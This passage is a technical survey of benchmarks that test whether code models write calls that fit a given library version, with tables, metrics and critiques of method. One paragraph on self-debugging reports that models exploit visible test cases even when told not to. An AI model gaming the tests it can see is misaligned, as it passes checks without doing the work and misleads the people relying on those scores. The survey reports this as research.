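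In the first GitChameleon, Islah and colleagues put the documentation of the right function directly into the prompt. This didn't consistently improve scores, and sometimes lowered them, probably because their models were older and mostly much smaller, though the prompts differed too.

### Results by kind of change

The hardest kind of library change differs between the two editions. In GitChameleon 2.0, problems about changed behaviour were the easiest, with success rates of 55% to 65% on the first attempt, and problems about new features were the hardest, at 25% to 50%. In the first edition, every model did very badly on changed behaviour, and most did well on new features.

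Changed behaviour is the smallest category in both, so a few problems could account for the reversal, and neither ranking is very reliable. New features may be hard because a model writing for PyTorch 1.9.0, for example, has to know that a function did not exist yet, and tutorials rarely mention functions that a library lacks.

### Taking away the problem statement

Misra and colleagues also tested coding assistants, products that give a model tools for editing files and running commands. Each assistant received a folder of Python files, one per problem. Each file began with comments listing the library, its version and any other packages, followed by the starter code. In one condition, the comments also included the problem statement. The team likens the other condition, which omitted it, to tab completion in a code editor.

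This is close to an experiment on format, because the problem, the target version and the tests stay the same while the task changes from following an instruction to completing unfinished code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by six pairings of assistant and model.

| Assistant | Model | With statement | Without statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | GPT-4.1 | 55.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 32.0 |
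| Cline | GPT-4.1 | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Cline | GPT-4.1-mini | 42.1 | 27.1 |
| Cline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| Goose | GPT-4o | 36.9 | 36.3 |

Five of the six scores fall by at least 11 points, but the comparison doesn't isolate the format, because it also removes the description of what to write. In the seaborn problem, the starter code names a violin plot but doesn't mention a bandwidth of 1.5, so without the statement a model can pass only by luck, however well it knows seaborn. On the other hand, a function called `bessel_i0` that takes one array of numbers shows almost the whole task. The drop therefore depends on how many of the 328 functions have informative names, and it doesn't measure the difference between two skills. A fairer test would have kept the description and changed only its form, for instance by moving it into a docstring.

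Most of the assistants solved about a third of the problems, which is surprisingly many given that they had little more than a function's name, its arguments and a version number.

The choice of assistant mattered too. Goose and Cline are both general-purpose assistants, and with GPT-4.1 they scored within a point of each other when they had the statement. When they had only the code fragment, Cline scored 19 points higher, twice Goose's score. Goose with GPT-4o scored almost the same with or without the statement, and the paper doesn't explain why. Internet access and a terminal didn't always help. For example, Claude Code scored 48.8% with the statement, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own.

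### Giving the error back

The second change to the format is self-debugging. When a model's first answer failed, GitChameleon 2.0 gave the model that answer, the model's own explanation of the code and the error from the visible test, and asked for a corrected version. This adds a code repair task after the instruction task. The problem statement stays in the prompt this time.

All twenty models with scores both before and after the repair step improved, but their ranking changed almost completely. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from first to eighteenth, as its score rose only from 51.2% to 57.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 44.2% to 70.4% and took first place. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, moved from next to last to third. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between results before and after repair is about 0.08, close to none, whereas in LiveCodeBench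 the correlation between writing and self-repair was 0.98.

The share of failures that each model repaired shows the same pattern, and it excludes problems the model solved the first time. o1 turned a net 13% of its failures into passes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 47% and GPT-4.1-nano 51%. This probably doesn't mean that GPT-4.1-nano is the best debugger of the four, because a weak model's failures may include many simple slips that any error message would expose, while o1's failures may be the problems that are hard for every model.

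The two columns also differ in the number of attempts. A model that gets the error also gets a second attempt, and second attempts help even without feedback. In the first GitChameleon, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the scores of models trained to follow instructions by 14.8 points on average, while showing them the error raised their single-attempt scores by 5.4. GitChameleon 2.0 doesn't test a second attempt without the error message, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the message.

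The message can also contain the answer. In the seaborn example, it gives both of the arguments that the model should have used, so the model can follow the correction without recalling what changed in version 0.13.0. For problems like this one, the repair step no longer tests recall of the API, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

A second measure in the paper, the API hit rate, suggests that many repairs didn't involve finding the intended API. It is the share of answers that call every library function in the reference solution. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the hit rate rose by less than six points after the repair step, from 43.8% to 49.4%, while the score rose by 26 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hit rate rose by less than two points and the score by 17. Most of the new passes must therefore have come from fixing other faults or from reaching the right result by another route.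 These are valid ways to repair code, but they are weak evidence that the models had learned which API belongs to which version.

Some of the repairs satisfied only the test that the model had seen, so the hidden-test scores are more reliable here. Visible-test scores were already higher than hidden-test scores before the repairs, and the gap widened afterwards for all twenty models. For GPT-4.1 it grew from 0.6 to 13.4 points, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 7 to 10. A model could produce this pattern without exploiting the test, by fixing the reported fault and missing another. But *Artificial or Just Artful?* found, on BigCodeBench, that models use clues from visible tests even when told not to.

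Misra and colleagues also let models run their own code without giving them a test. They compared web-search agents with and without a sandbox, an isolated environment with the right packages installed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo search solved 41.7% of the problems without the sandbox and 55.3% with it. The score rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool, and fell by two points in the other. Because there was no test to leak, this is better evidence that trying out code in the target version helps. However, the agent harness itself lowered GPT-4o's score, from 49.1% as a plain model to between 23.9% and 33.5% as a search agent without the sandbox.

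Neither experiment covers code updating, a gap Misra and colleagues list among their limitations. They suggest giving a model a solution for PyTorch 1.8 and asking it to adapt the code to 1.9 or 1.7, which would show whether the existing solution helps or misleads the model.

### What models choose when nobody names a version

Every prompt in GitChameleon 2.0 names a library version. A model might pass some problems without this information because the code it usually writes happens to work with the target version, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many. LibEvoBench, covered in a later section, does vary this part of the prompt. A related question is which version a model writes for when the prompt doesn't name one.

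Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, covering 267 libraries. The prompts asked for version numbers but didn't suggest any. The model had to write the version in a comment beside each import in one set-up, and supply a requirements file in the other.

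How often the models gave a library's version depended heavily on where they had to write it. GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of the libraries it used when writing them in comments, but for 6% when writing them in a requirements file. Across all ten models, the range was 27% to 95% for comments and 6% to 59% for requirements files. Version numbers have a practical effect in the requirements file because the installer reads it and ignores comments.

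The models mostly named the same few releases. In the comments, 75% of the versions given for Requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although Requests has more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. About 11% of the version numbers in the comments matched no release. Some of these were close to real ones, such as 4.8.0 for the image library OpenCV, whose real version numbers have a fourth part.

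The chosen versions were also old, with median release dates 9 to 31 months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. For GPT-5.4 the lag was about 16 months. Wang and colleagues took the cutoffs of several open models, including those at both ends of the range, from the models' own answers, which are unreliable. The general pattern doesn't depend on these models. It arises because a version released two years before the cutoff has had two years to appear in tutorials and projects, while one released the month before has hardly appeared anywhere.

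An old version is fine if it installs and the code fits it, but the answers often failed one of these conditions. Wang and colleagues installed the versions given in the comments under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, which looks for calls that don't match the installed library. Between 20% and 63% of the answers passed, depending on the model, and most failures happened during installation. One cause was that Python 3.12 no longer includes `distutils`, which many older packages need to install. On BigCodeBench tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers passed these checks under Python 3.10 and 34% under Python 3.12.

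The researchers then put a recent version of each library in the prompt, choosing one without known security flaws where they could. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the share of answers that passed the tests went from 6–49% across models to 32–52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 7% to 46%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 49% to 47%; the versions it chose itself had nearly always installed. For most models, stating a version made a large difference, but mainly because the packages now installed and the code could run. Adding descriptions of the library's functions for that version changed scores by no more than four points. GPT-4.1 gained ten points from documentation in GitChameleon 2.0, where every problem depends on a change in the API.

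## The deprecated-API study and LibEvolutionEval: completing unfinished code

In GitChameleon 2.0, the prompt names a library version and usually describes the task. Autocomplete in a code editor often has neither a version nor a description, so the model has to continue an unfinished function from the code on the screen. Two studies test models under these conditions. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang team from the previous section) counted how often models suggest deprecated calls. *LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models write the right call for a particular library version.

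### Cutting a function at the call

Both teams take real code in which a function calls a library, cut the function off at the call, and ask the model for what comes next. The original programmer's line is the reference answer. Nobody has to write problems by hand, so these studies can be much larger than GitChameleon 2.0. Each has more than 28,000 tasks.

In this simplified example from Wang and colleagues, a function uses PyTorch to find a least-squares solution, which is the best approximate answer to a set of equations that may have no exact one.

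```python
def least_squares(self, a, b):
    assert version.parse(torch.__version__) >= version.parse("1.9.0")
    a, b = self.auto_cast(a, b)
    ________
    return solution, residuals, rank, singular_values
```

The model gets the first three lines and has to write the fourth, which in the original calls `torch.linalg.lstsq`. PyTorch's developers deprecated an older function for the same job, `torch.lstsq`, in version 1.9. No instruction mentions a version, but the second line stops the program if PyTorch is older than 1.9.0, which is a strong hint that the code's author was using the new function.

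When a programmer edits a file, there is usually code after the cursor as well as before it. In fill-in-the-middle, the model gets the code on both sides of the gap and writes what goes between. Language models write from left to right, so developers train them for this task by rearranging some of the training files. They cut each of these files into three pieces, move the middle piece to the end and mark the joins. The model then learns to write the middle piece after reading the other two.

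The code after the gap can reveal the answer. In the example, the last line returns four values, which is another clue to use the new function, because `torch.linalg.lstsq` produces four and `torch.lstsq` produced two. Fill-in-the-middle also has its own kind of failure, in which models that can't find a valid completion copy the code before or after the gap (*SynthCoder*, 2025).

### Pairing old and new calls

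Wang and colleagues covered eight Python libraries: PyTorch, TensorFlow, Transformers, NumPy, pandas, SciPy, scikit-learn and seaborn. Two of the researchers separately read the documentation and release notes for versions released since January 2019, looking for deprecated functions with a named replacement. A third settled their disagreements. They found 247 pairs of deprecated APIs and their replacements.

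The team then searched public code for functions that call either member of a pair. A line such as `lstsq(a, b)` doesn't show which of the two APIs it calls, so they traced import statements and variable types. After they dropped pairs with too few examples, 145 remained. The search found 9,022 functions that use a deprecated API, called outdated functions below, and 19,103 that use a replacement, called current functions. Each function supplied one prompt, for a total of 28,125.

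Whether an API is current depends on the date. PyTorch's developers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in June 2021.

The seven models were DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, StarCoder2 3B, CodeLlama 7B, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Salesforce's CodeGen. All date from early 2024 or before. Each wrote one completion per prompt, choosing the most likely token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. Only GPT-3.5 received an instruction, which was to write the next line of the function.

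Wang and colleagues score completions by which API they use, without running any code. They call a completion plausible if it uses either API in the pair. The deprecated rate is the share of plausible completions that use the old one.

### Old surroundings, old calls

The table gives the share of all completions that were plausible, then the deprecated rate for each kind of function, in percent.

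| Model | Plausible | Deprecated rate, outdated functions | Deprecated rate, current functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0 | 77.7 | 9.0 |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8 | 89.6 | 11.3 |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7 | 90.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0 | 69.7 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3 | 79.4 | 17.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4 | 86.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2 | 85.7 | 17.8 |

These models mostly picked whichever API the original programmer had used and had no general preference for old APIs. When CodeLlama wrote a plausible completion, it matched the programmer's choice 87% of the time in outdated functions and 88% in current ones.

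The likely reason is that a language model chooses each token by how well it fits the text so far. Old calls tend to appear in the training data near other old code, with its own variable names and helper functions. When the same surroundings turn up in a prompt, they make the old call more likely. Wang and colleagues checked this by measuring how likely each open model found the two names after each prompt. For a name made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, they added up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

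log P(name | prompt) = Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

In all six open models, the old name was on average more likely than the new name after outdated code, and less likely after current code. The sum used to measure likelihood favours short names, and replacements are often longer, but length can't explain why the result reverses with the surrounding code.

The code around deprecated calls does differ from the code around their replacements. For each pair, the team collected the variable and function names used in the two groups of functions, and on average 27% of the names appeared in both. Where old and new code look alike, a model has fewer clues about which one to use. In PyTorch 1.9, many linear algebra functions moved to `torch.linalg` with little change in how programmers use them, and the deprecated rate for PyTorch was about 50–70%, compared with below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn.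 Part of the gap with NumPy may come from the prompts, since 42% of the PyTorch functions were outdated, compared with 16% of the NumPy ones. The prompts don't explain the gap with scikit-learn, where 45% of the functions were outdated.

The comparison between outdated and current functions still shows only a correlation, because the two groups contain different code. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the context while keeping the task the same. They took 17 helper functions whose arguments had changed, from five Python projects, and asked models to complete code that calls them. With a snippet showing the old version of the function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the outdated call in 15 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 13. With the current snippet, neither model wrote an outdated call. With no snippet, they also wrote no outdated calls, but they almost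 never got the current call right.

This is good evidence that outdated context can cause models to write outdated calls, though the sample is small and the prompt asked the models to use the snippet. Weng and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. Their snippets also showed the models exactly how to call the function, whereas the surrounding code in the deprecated-API study gives only indirect clues.

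When the surrounding code is familiar, models copy old bugs as well as old calls. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completes a piece of code with its original bug, although the project's developers had since fixed it.

Copying the surrounding code can be correct. A function in a project pinned to PyTorch 1.6 should call `torch.lstsq`, but Wang and colleagues didn't record which version each project used. Their 70–90% figure for outdated functions therefore includes both mistakes and correct answers. The 9–18% figure for current functions is better evidence of mistakes, because the programmer evidently had access to the new API.

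### The 37.4% figure

For both groups of functions together, GPT-3.5 had the highest deprecated rate of the seven models, at 37.4%. This is a share of its plausible completions, which were 13.2% of the total, so GPT-3.5 wrote the deprecated member of the pair in about 5% of all its completions. Later papers, including *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), wrongly quote the 37.4% as a share of all the API calls that GPT-3.5 predicted.

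The figure also depends on the mix of prompts, which contained about twice as many current functions as outdated ones. With equal numbers of each, the same behaviour would have given a rate of about 49%, so the separate rates for outdated and current functions are more informative than the combined one.

### ReplaceAPI and InsertPrompt

Wang and colleagues tested two ways to correct a deprecated call without retraining the model. Both check each completion against the list of 145 pairs.

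ReplaceAPI deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and has the model continue from there. InsertPrompt adds a code comment telling the model to use the new API instead of the old one, then has the model write the line again. The team tested both on current functions where the model had suggested the deprecated API. In the table, "fixed" is the percentage of new completions that call the replacement, and "exact" is the percentage that match the programmer's line, ignoring the names of the variables that store the result.

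| Model | ReplaceAPI: fixed | ReplaceAPI: exact | InsertPrompt: fixed | InsertPrompt: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 92.1 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 8.9 |
| CodeGen 2B | 88.2 | 38.8 | 66.1 | 23.3 |
| CodeGen 6B | 85.2 | 43.5 | 77.4 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 99.6 | 31.7 | 93.5 | 24.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 90.9 | 42.2 | 85.3 | 29.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5 | 48.1 | 95.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 97.2 | 20.5 |

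ReplaceAPI's high fix rates are unsurprising because the method inserts the correct name itself. It can still fail if the model adds to that name. In one case, ReplaceAPI inserted `tf.saved_model.load` and CodeGen 2B continued with `_meta_graph_def`, resulting in a call to a function that doesn't exist. GPT-3.5 has no ReplaceAPI score because users can't intervene while it is generating code.

The exact-match scores are lower partly because changing the function's name is often not enough. ReplaceAPI keeps whatever comes before the old call, so a line that begins `solution, qr = torch.lstsq(` becomes `solution, qr = torch.linalg.lstsq(`. The new function returns four values, but the line assigns them to only two variables, so Python raises an error. The new function also takes its arguments in a different order.

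Lin and colleagues object that an editor using ReplaceAPI has to wait for the whole completion and check it before showing anything, then run the model again if it finds an old call. They propose model editing instead, which changes a small part of the model's weights so that the model writes the new API in the first place. They tested this on three small open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. On the prompts used for the edits, their best method reproduced the programmer's whole line in 64–92% of cases, compared with 13–23% for ReplaceAPI.

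But this test closely resembles the examples used to edit the models. On other functions that need the same API, the edited models matched the whole line in 10–21% of cases and ReplaceAPI in 14–23%. ReplaceAPI got the API name right in about 97% of cases, compared with 74–84% for the edited models. Editing avoids the delay, but these results don't show that it teaches a model to use the new API in unfamiliar code.

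Neither ReplaceAPI nor InsertPrompt accounts for the target version. In a project that must stay on an old release, either could replace a working call with one that doesn't exist in that release.

### LibEvolutionEval

LibEvolutionEval ties each task to a specific library version. Kuhar and colleagues, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, collected code from GitHub projects that list the exact library versions they use. About 4,500 tasks cover versions of eight libraries from 2019 to 2023: PyTorch, torchvision, SciPy, pandas, Matplotlib, Pillow, PyYAML and tqdm. About 30,000 more cover PyTorch and Matplotlib in more detail. The team generated many of these from each version's documentation, using a template that gives a function's description and required arguments and leaves the model to supply its name.

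In one task, the model has to complete code that solves a system of linear equations. The right call is `torch.solve` in PyTorch 1.2 and `torch.linalg.solve` in version 2.2. The model's answer was right for 2.2 and wrong for 1.2. Kuhar and colleagues leave the start of the expression, such as `torch`, before the gap to indicate which library to use. They also remove comments because these might reveal the answer.

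The score is based on the API calls in the completion. Precision is the share of the model's calls that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the model wrote. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference has two calls and the model writes only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Spacing and brackets don't affect this score, but using a different API that does the same job lowers it.

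The table shows F1 in percent under three conditions: the code alone, the code with a comment stating the library version, and the code with both that comment and retrieved documentation for that version.

| Model and format | Library | Code alone | With version | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B, fill-in-the-middle | PyTorch | 68.8 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
| | Matplotlib | 69.7 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
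| Mistral 7B, preceding code only | PyTorch | 65.8 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| | Matplotlib | 60.2 | 61.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction with an example | PyTorch | 64.3 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| | Matplotlib | 52.5 | 53.1 | 66.7 |

Kuhar and colleagues write that stating the version significantly improves accuracy, but the gains are only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Cipollone and colleagues found no gain with models from 2026 in a completion test covered in the next section.

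Documentation adds another 1.6 to 13.6 points, but the search for it relied on the correct completion, which a real editor wouldn't have. The team showed that completion to Claude 2, an Anthropic model, and asked for a description that didn't name the function or its arguments, to use as the search query. An editor would have to search from the unfinished code, so the gain would probably be smaller.

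The table can't show which format is best either, because each model used a different one. StarCoder2 may score highest because it was given the code after the gap, because its developers trained it specifically for code, or for both reasons.

#### Results by version

Accuracy on new functions fell for releases after a model's knowledge cutoff. The older CodeGen 1.0, with a cutoff in 2022, scored 53–56% on functions that were new in the 2020 to 2022 Matplotlib releases, 44% on those new in 2023 and 41% on those new in 2024. Its score on all Matplotlib functions fell much less, from 63% to 59%. Kuhar and colleagues suggest that tests like this could help estimate a model's cutoff.

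StarCoder2, released in 2024, had the opposite problem with functions that were about to disappear. (LibEvolutionEval calls these functions "deprecated", but defines them as those missing from the next version it covers.) It scored 39% on such functions in Matplotlib's 2019 release and 57% on those in the 2023 release. The team attributes this to newer models forgetting old APIs. Each release has only 40 such tasks, so each score could have a standard error of up to 8 points. In PyTorch, StarCoder2 also did worse on new and disappearing functions than on the full set, but the gap ranged from 2 to 16 points with no steady trend.

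StarCoder2 did better when the code already contained an object from the library. For example, the model may have to complete `X.round` after an earlier line creates `X` with a PyTorch function. That earlier call comes from the right version of the library and narrows the choice of completions. Surrounding code also influenced completions in the deprecated-API study, but here it helps.

### Several right answers, one reference

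Completion tests measure what a model writes by default, which matters for autocomplete because programmers accept suggestions without first explaining the task or the library version. Without that explanation, the completions are also hard to score. In the deprecated-API study, between 77% and 91% of completions used neither the deprecated API nor its replacement. Wang and colleagues don't call these completions wrong, since many may be reasonable ways to continue the function, but they exclude them from the deprecated rate. Each model's rate therefore comes from a different small set of prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

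Liu and colleagues asked a model five times to complete a function that checks whether an object is close to its goal. One answer used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, and the other three used functions such as `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose`, which measure closeness in other ways. The answers are not all equivalent, but there is no good reason to accept only one without knowing what the programmer wanted. Liu and colleagues therefore train models to avoid the deprecated call without requiring a particular replacement. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) instead trains models to use the replacement.

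Text-similarity scoring can also reward bad answers, as it did with `pd.append`. Lin and colleagues' results show this on a larger scale. They chose test cases where Qwen2.5-Coder used the deprecated API, and before the model was edited, it named the right API in 2.7% of them. It still scored 63.4% on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

Running the code would not always reveal a deprecated call, because the call may still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore reports two scores. Its best customized model passed 26.8% of tasks when only current APIs counted as correct, and 31.7% when deprecated ones counted too.

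Later studies that reuse the 145 pairs have mostly tested small open models, which still write deprecated calls. Lin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both started with 65,596 functions that use a current API. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder 3B consistently chose the deprecated API for about 2% of the functions and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B for 1.6%, although Qwen's training data is a year newer. When Liu and colleagues sampled five completions for each function, the deprecated call appeared at least once in about 9% of cases for Qwen and 8% for DeepSeek. These percentages are shares of all prompts, so they aren't comparable with the 9–18% above. Calculated the same way, DeepSeek's rate in the original study is about 1.4%, close to Lin and colleagues' result. These models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their rates are weak evidence of what the leading models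 would suggest in an editor.

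## LibEvoBench: adding information to the prompt one piece at a time

A model may fill a gap with the wrong call because it misinterprets the programmer's intent, has not learned the right API, or writes the call for another version of the library. LibEvolutionEval began to separate these causes by adding a version comment to the prompt and then documentation. LibEvoBench, published in June 2026 by Cipollone and colleagues at JetBrains Research and Delft University of Technology, adds information in smaller steps and tests newer models. It has about 124,000 test items covering ten versions each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy. The team chose the versions that GitHub projects pin most often, many of which are several years old.

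### Three tasks

In the API calling task, the model fills a gap in real code, as in the two completion studies above. The code comes from public projects that pin an exact library version. The team ran a code-analysis tool against that version to identify which API each line calls.

In API identification, the model gets a module, a version and a description of a function, but no code, and supplies the function's name. In one item, the model has to complete `scipy.fft.___` in SciPy 1.7 with the name of the function that computes the inverse fast Hankel transform, which is `ifht`. The description also includes the name of the inverse function, `fht`, so a model could guess `ifht` without ever having seen it.

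In signature recall, the model gets a function's full name and a library version, and writes the parameters from memory. For `torch.ao.nn.intrinsic.qat.LinearReLU` in PyTorch 2.3, the answer is `LinearReLU(in_features, out_features, bias=True, qconfig=None)`. Programmers seldom need to do this, but parameters are the part that changes most often between versions.

LibEvoBench doesn't run the model's code. It scores names by exact match and signature recall by F1, calculated over parameters.

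### Four prompts for one missing call

API calling has four versions, which Cipollone and colleagues number from 0 to 3. The code below is shortened from one of their prompts, where the missing call is `torch.compile`. The comments follow their templates, but the description is paraphrased.

Level 0 has only the code:

```python
if cfg.compile:
    print(f"Compiling model ...")
    model = torch.________
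```

Level 1 adds a description of the missing API, with its name removed:

```python
# Documentation
# Optimizes a model or function using a chosen backend.
if cfg.compile:
    print(f"Compiling model ...")
    model = torch.________
```

Level 2 adds the target version:

```python
# requires: torch==2.2
# Documentation
# Optimizes a model or function using a chosen backend.
if cfg.compile:
    print(f"Compiling model ...")
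    model = torch.________
```

Level 3 gives the name and the version, and leaves the model to recall the parameters:

```python
# requires: torch==2.2
# API: torch.compile
if cfg.compile:
    print(f"Compiling model ...")
    model = torch.________
```

This snippet is easy because the code around the gap contains two references to compiling. In other snippets, the description may be the only useful clue.

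Levels 0 to 2 all test whether the model can identify the API that belongs in the gap, and they use the same metric. Level 3 provides the API name and tests whether the model can supply the arguments. It also omits the description, so its prompt isn't just the level 2 prompt with more information. The metric changes from an exact match on the name to a score for the parameters, which Cipollone and colleagues describe as precision in one place and recall in another.

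Scores at level 3 therefore can't be compared with those at the other levels, although one of the paper's charts shows all four together. For PyTorch APIs that changed between versions, GPT-4.1 scored 62.9% at level 2 and had a parameter recall of 84.0% at level 3. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 90.4% and 89.2%. These figures show only that GPT-4.1 was much better at filling in arguments than at choosing the function. The 21-point rise for GPT-4.1 and the slight drop for GPT-5.5 don't measure the effect of adding the name.

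### Stable and evolving APIs, and four classes of answer

LibEvoBench classes an API as stable if its signature is the same in every version the benchmark covers, and as evolving if it appears, disappears or changes its signature within those versions. Evolving APIs make up 33–71% of each library's public functions, classes and methods. They make up only about 15–18% of those in the API calling task, because programmers mostly call the parts of a library that don't change.

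To decide whether an API existed in a version, the team checked the official documentation and the installed library. If the maintainers had dropped an API from the documentation, the team counted it as removed even if it still worked. An answer can therefore count as out of date and still run, as in the study of deprecated APIs.

Every answer falls into one of four classes. Suppose the right call is `np.all` and the target is a NumPy version without `np.alltrue`:

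| Class | Name in LibEvoBench | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | `np.all` |
| Valid but wrong | Invalid | `np.any` |
| Right for another version | Anachronistic | `np.alltrue` |
| Never existed | Unknown | `np.every` |

The third class is a little broader than its label because it includes any API from another version. For example, `np.sometrue`, an old name for `np.any`, would count even though it was never the right answer here. Parameters have no "valid but wrong" class, and "never existed" is less certain for them because some functions accept arguments that their signatures don't list.

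### The combined score

Cipollone and colleagues combine the results into a Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each version of a library, let S be the score on stable APIs and E the score on evolving ones. Their harmonic mean is

B = 2SE / (S + E).

The score for one task and one library is then

mean of B − 0.5 × standard deviation of E − 0.5 × A,

where the mean and the standard deviation are taken over versions, and A is the percentage of answers about evolving APIs that belong to another version. SEUS is the average over all tasks and libraries.

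In an example with invented numbers, a model scores 90 on stable APIs in each of two versions, but on evolving APIs it scores 80 in the first and 60 in the second. B is 84.7 for the first version and 72.0 for the second, with a mean of 78.4. The standard deviation of 80 and 60 is 10, which lowers the score by 5 points. If 4% of the model's answers belong to another version, the score drops by 2 more points, to 71.4. A second model that scores 70 on evolving APIs in both versions, with everything else the same, gets 76.8 because its results are more consistent.

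In practice, the penalties are small. The table shows eight of the 13 models, with the gap calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
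| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

SEUS ranks the 13 models in almost the same order as their scores on stable APIs alone, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The correlation is probably this high partly because the models differ so widely. The gap column is more informative about library changes than SEUS.

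### The gap between stable and evolving APIs

All 13 models did worse overall on evolving APIs. Cipollone and colleagues give the gap for the strongest models as 7–10 points in one part of their text and 5–10 in another, but on their leaderboard it is 5.6 to 6.9 points for the top three.

Most of the gap comes from remembering parameters. Averaged over the three libraries, GPT-5.5's gap was 10.9 points in signature recall, 4.9 in API identification and 3.7 in API calling at level 1. For PyTorch calls it was only 1.4 points, within the margin of error. When completing NumPy code, some weaker models did better on evolving APIs than on stable ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 72.3% on evolving APIs and 65.9% on stable ones.

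Stable and evolving APIs are different functions, so some of the gap may exist because the evolving ones are more obscure or have more parameters. The trend over time is better evidence that change itself matters. From the oldest PyTorch release to the newest, the gap grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1 and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Sonnet 4.6, while scores on stable APIs stayed nearly flat. The three sizes of Qwen3.5 declined by about the same amount, although the larger models started higher.

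Knowledge cutoffs explain only part of this decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark, and their gaps still widened. For models with cutoffs inside the benchmark's range, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and another 8.3 after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code for each version had accumulated by training time. That fits the tendency, described earlier, for models to name library releases a year or two older than their cutoffs.

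Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still grew at about the same rate. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points.

### The description helps, the version number hardly does

Adding the description raised API calling scores by 10 to 20 points for every model. The description doesn't name the API, so this gain differs from the ten points that GPT-4.1 gained from retrieved documentation in GitChameleon 2.0. At least part of the description's benefit must come from showing what the programmer wanted, which is often unclear from the code alone.

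Adding the version number to the prompt made almost no difference. On evolving PyTorch APIs, it changed the score by +1.2 points for GPT-5.1, +1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points. Cipollone and colleagues call the models "version-oblivious" and conclude that they lack the version-specific knowledge to use the number.

That claim may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the version number seldom changes the right answer. Each snippet appears only with the version that its own project used, and the description usually fits just one function. Even on evolving APIs, no more than 2.5% of any model's level 2 answers came from another version, which suggests that there were few errors a version number could correct. Far more answers were valid but wrong (20.1% for GPT-4.1 on PyTorch) or named an API that had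 never existed (15.6%). The `torch.solve` task in LibEvolutionEval is a stronger test because the two versions need different calls.

Signature recall gives better evidence that models confuse versions. Although the prompt always states the version, 4% to 14% of the parameters that models wrote for changed signatures belonged to another version. For GPT-5.5, the range was 4.0% to 6.3%, depending on the library. Without a comparison prompt that omits the version, we can't tell whether stating it helped.

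### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

The descriptions in LibEvoBench cover only what a function does. Documentation for a new release can also contradict what the model learned, and the model then has to stop using the API it learned. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) calls this a knowledge conflict, defined as a prompt that contradicts the answer the model gives without that prompt.

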